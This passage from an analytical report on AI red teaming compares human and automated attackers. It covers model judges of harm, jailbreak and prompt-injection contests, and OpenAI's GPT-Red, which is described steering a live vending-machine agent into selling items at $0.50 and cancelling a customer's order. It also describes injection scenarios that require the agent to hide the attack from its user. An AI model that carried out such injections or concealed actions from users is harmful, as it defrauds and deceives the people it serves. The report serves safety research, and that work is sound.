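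The judges agreed with each other no more than chance would predict on the safety of automated decisions and of advice in regulated fields such as finance (alpha of −0.04), even though their labels matched 74% of the time. Most of the judges labelled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, which is a disagreement about policy.

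Vishnubhotla and colleagues used no human labels, so their study can't show which judge was right. The comparison with violence also makes the judges look somewhat better than they are, because the model that wrote the replies usually refused the violent requests, and refusals are easy to recognise.

### When people set the standard

A study that uses human labels as the right answers can't show that a judge is better than people. If the judge flags a harm that the labellers missed, that counts as a false alarm. If the labellers were wrong about 10% of replies, a perfect judge would score 90%, while one that copied all their mistakes would score 100%.

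A majority vote also hides how divided the labellers were. In the suicide-risk study, the three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of ratings and split two to one on nearly all the rest. In the most common disagreement between two clinicians, one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a study whose team included a Microsoft researcher, found much deeper disagreement. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

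The psychiatrists agreed least about whether a reply was clear about the chatbot's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both standards are reasonable, but an average of the two psychiatrists' scores reflects neither one's judgement. Jafari and colleagues didn't test a model judge, but one that matched either psychiatrist perfectly would look badly wrong by the other's standard.

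Clinicians in the suicide-risk study agreed much more closely than this. They had detailed descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. But people still have to settle their disagreements when they write the criteria. For example, somebody has to decide whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. Only then can a human or model mark it down for failing to.

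Organisers of a public red teaming contest at DEF CON 2024, a hacker conference, tried to settle such questions with a written standard. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that participants had to show that a model departed significantly from its model card, which describes how it should behave, and that their prompts were statistically likely to produce the flaw. Even so, a team of judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand. CSET concluded that what counts as a harm is often "deeply subjective" and that organisations would probably still need subject matter experts. CSET doesn't report a trial of a model judge on the same submissions, so the contest doesn't show whether human judges were necessary.

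Researchers could sometimes check automated judges against outcomes instead of human labels. Running the exploits in an isolated system would show whether GPT-4o or the human labellers had judged them better. For conversations about mental health, researchers could follow what happened to real users, but that would take much longer than labelling replies, and one reply is rarely the only thing that affects how a person fares.

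## Do automated attackers now find more than people do?

Microsoft's AI Red Team argued that finding attacks that produce harmful replies takes human creativity. Since 2025, researchers have directly compared people with automated attackers at this task. In October 2025, people were still ahead on objectives set in advance. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting an automated attacker that easily beat people.

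### People who automated their attacks

Dreadnode, an AI security company, runs Crucible, an online platform where users practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret string of text. In April 2025 Dreadnode published an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Dreadnode appears to have counted all of a user's attempts on one challenge as a single success or failure, since that fits the results for the individual challenges.

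Dreadnode sorted the sessions by how users carried out their attacks, not by the kind of attack. Automated sessions sent messages at regular intervals and averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged eight. Some sessions may be in the wrong group, since a script that succeeds within seconds can look like a person typing.

The "automated" category includes people's own scripts, which might try hundreds of variations on an idea the user already had, and sessions that mixed scripted and manual attempts, so the label doesn't mean that a model worked alone. The mixed sessions succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones.

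The study therefore compares the 5.2% of users who used automation with those who didn't. The users who automated may have been more skilled or persistent. Automated approaches did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the choice of challenge doesn't explain the gap. On some of those 25, though, only one or two automated sessions succeeded.

When manual attackers succeeded, they were often faster than automated ones, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. Dreadnode says they were 5.2 times faster, though the ratio of those medians is nearly eight. Much of the difference may come from easy challenges, since few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes.

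Dreadnode has a commercial interest in these results because its platform automates red teaming. It later also tested models without a person writing the scripts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites a 2025 Dreadnode benchmark in which leading models solved up to 61% of 70 challenges on their own.

### A contest that people won

The best evidence in favour of human attackers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using several automated methods and a public contest with more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios, the contestants and an automated search faced the same task and defence. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks and improve them over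 as many as 800 tries.

At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares many people with one run of the search per scenario. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one would succeed. Nasr and colleagues thought more runs would have helped the search considerably.

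The result is much closer when the search is compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. So in late 2025 an automated attacker was already about as good as a committed contestant, though not as good as all the contestants combined.

Nasr and colleagues wrote that, "at a glance", they noticed no completely new strategy in what the search had found. This supports the AI Red Team's point about creativity, but known strategies were enough to break most of the defences.

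Good human attackers are also rare. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed another public contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote a set of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The average contestant is therefore a poor stand-in for an expert red teamer, which matters because OpenAI used this contest as its human baseline.

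### GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI announced a model trained specifically to attack other models. It learned through self-play, training alongside a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

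In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call this the largest documented safety training run. Milad Nasr, a lead author of the 2025 study, also co-wrote the paper.

To compare automated attackers with people, OpenAI built a replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had analysed. Each scenario requires an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in an email, file or other source that an AI agent will read. In 32 of the 41 original scenarios, an attack counted only if it passed two checks. A program had to confirm the harmful action, and a model judge had to find that the agent's final reply met further criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user.

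OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. It had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios.

The figure for people is hard to reconcile with the results of the original contest. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks on each model in each scenario, and their collection includes 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%). OpenAI may have used fewer scenarios or rerun the human attacks, some of which would have failed the second time, but it doesn't explain the difference in its announcement. GPT-Red would still be far ahead if the figure for people were 32%.

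The people also faced disadvantages that the percentages don't reflect. The organisers added GPT-5.1 to the contest late, and it drew the fewest attempts. They also hid the models' names, so nobody could target it specifically. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts GPT-Red made in each scenario. The result is good evidence that a specialised attacker can beat a crowd at this task, but weaker evidence that it would beat a team of experts given several weeks with the same target.

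Appen made a similar objection, pointing out that the comparison covers one kind of attack in predefined scenarios and isn't a general ranking of people and machines. Appen sells human data work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. OpenAI has an interest in the opposite conclusion, because it built the attacker, the target and the replica, and it advertises its newer model, GPT-5.6, as more robust thanks to GPT-Red.

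OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that took real orders and ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It met all three of its objectives: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The test did not compare GPT-Red with human attackers.

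In a separate test on ten scenarios, GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent more often than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI only instructed it to attack. PyRIT normally relies on instructed models, so a poor result from it may be due to the attacker model available to the operator rather than the limits of automation. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so Microsoft's operators can't use it with PyRIT.

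OpenAI also credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attack. That would be the clearest sign of creativity, but people had probably already thought of it. Dziemian and colleagues list a class with the same name among the strategies people used in the contest, where it had the highest success rate. The two may differ in detail, because OpenAI describes attacks typed directly to the model and the contest used planted text.

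OpenAI's process still relies on people. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red may control and what counts as a successful attack, so GPT-Red doesn't decide these itself. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. According to press coverage of the launch, people were still needed for attacks that involve images or unfold over several turns.

Other companies are also still paying for human attackers. The AI company Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it is co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with other leading labs, and calls it the largest and most realistic AI red teaming challenge so far. The labs evidently expect people to find something, though they may also want attacks from outside the labs, whether people or automated tools produce them.

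### An agent that assembles the operation

GPT-Red writes attacks, but a red teaming operation also involves choosing methods, connecting the tools, running them and sorting the results. Dreadnode has built an agent for these steps. An operator describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes the code, runs it and produces a report.

Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, lead author on Dreadnode's paper, also co-wrote the PyRIT paper and *Lessons*. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that PyRIT and similar tools make operators spend more time building workflows than probing the target.

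In Dheekonda and colleagues' case study, the agent tested Llama Scout, a Meta model, against 68 harmful objectives in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. The paper's title describes a reduction "from Weeks to Hours", but they timed only the agent's test and didn't have anyone run the same test with older tools. They also say that a full operation would take days, and that they haven't compared the agent's choice of methods with an expert's.

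The results list 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The reported success rate of about 85% matches a wider count of 573 "findings", which seems to include 152 low-severity results from replies that the same table counts as refusals. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, which is another reason to have a person check them.

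The case study shows that an agent can take over much of the technical work that PyRIT originally left to the operator. But the 68 objectives came from a set that Dreadnode had already prepared.

### Reaching an objective and choosing one

Defenders of manual red teaming can accept every result so far and still argue that people did the most important part when they set each contest's objective, decided what the attacker could control and defined success. An attacker could win every contest without being able to do any of the three broader tasks that *Lessons* reserves for people: deciding which risks matter, attacking whole systems and defining new harms.

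Researchers who automate attacks partly agree that testing still needs people. Dheekonda and colleagues write that their agent "does not replace human judgment" and leave people to decide what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk is acceptable. That is close to the position in *Lessons*, which Dheekonda co-wrote. But researchers who favor automation don't want people to do the steps between choosing what to probe and interpreting the findings by hand. OpenAI adds that people, however creative, can't produce enough varied attacks to train a robust model.

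A stronger answer is that models can also propose objectives. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, an earlier account of OpenAI's methods, describes telling GPT-4 Turbo to look for illicit advice and having it suggest specific things an attacker might ask for. This is useful because a person who has to write several hundred objectives will probably miss some that a model would include, but the model was working within a category OpenAI had already chosen.

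Choosing which risks matter most in a particular product is harder, and someone else still has to do it even when the attacker is very autonomous. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a "fully autonomous" red teaming agent that needs only a list of malicious goals and a way to check whether it has achieved them. For a company testing a new medical assistant, writing that list may take most of the effort.

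There is no obvious reason why a current model couldn't draft the list from a product's documentation. A fair test would measure whether the model's list or one written by experienced operators better predicted the failures that users met after release. None of these studies did that, so the claim that people choose objectives better remains untested.

### Attacking a whole system

Agents have made more progress on whole systems, and some of the best evidence comes from Microsoft. Its *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, which looks for security flaws in the company's software. Some of MDASH's developers had been on the team that won a US government competition with a program that found and patched real bugs in open-source software without human direction.

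MDASH divides the work among specialised agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they prepare the code, scan it, check suspected flaws, remove duplicates and try to prove that each remaining flaw is real. In June, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reported that engineers working on Windows, Azure and identity systems were using MDASH in their normal security work. In October, Kim's *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (2026) reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab, the group behind MDASH, was extending its research from Windows to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

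Microsoft now relies on agents for a kind of security research that until recently depended on skilled people working through code by hand. Specialists can still supply facts about Windows that, as SiliconANGLE reports, the models can't infer on their own, and a human engineer reviews the findings, according to a news story reposted on longform.social. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in this work. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* describes a related security service that was due to open to customers in August, and reports that MDASH scored 96% on a standard test of finding vulnerabilities.

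MDASH doesn't directly test the AI Red Team's claim, though, because it looks for flaws in conventional code. The team's whole-system attack, which stole private data, also relied on a weakness in the language model. An automated attacker could easily check whether it had obtained the data, but noticing that several minor weaknesses add up to a serious one is hard.

The vending machine test is closer to an attack on a whole system because GPT-Red had to work through an agent that could change prices and place orders. The agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* can also combine attacks at several points in a system. These results and MDASH's make it hard to argue that attacking a whole system requires a person. People may still be better at attacking a large, unfamiliar product, where nobody has built a simulation for an automated attacker to practise on.

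### Recognising a new kind of harm

The case for human testers is strongest for harms that nobody has yet described. Outside testers who tried GPT-4o's speech feature before release found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated attacker trying to extract dangerous advice would have recorded those conversations as failed attempts.

Training can make this problem worse. GPT-Red earns rewards for failures that fit a scenario's definition, so it has no incentive to report strange behavior outside that definition. A human tester who hears their own voice coming back from the system will probably mention it, even if they were assigned to test something else.

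This is partly due to how developers have built automated attackers. A second model could read or listen to every conversation, far more than a human team could, and flag anything unexpected. It might well have caught the imitated voice. But models do unexpected things all the time, most of them harmless, so somebody would still have to decide which ones deserve a new category and new tests.
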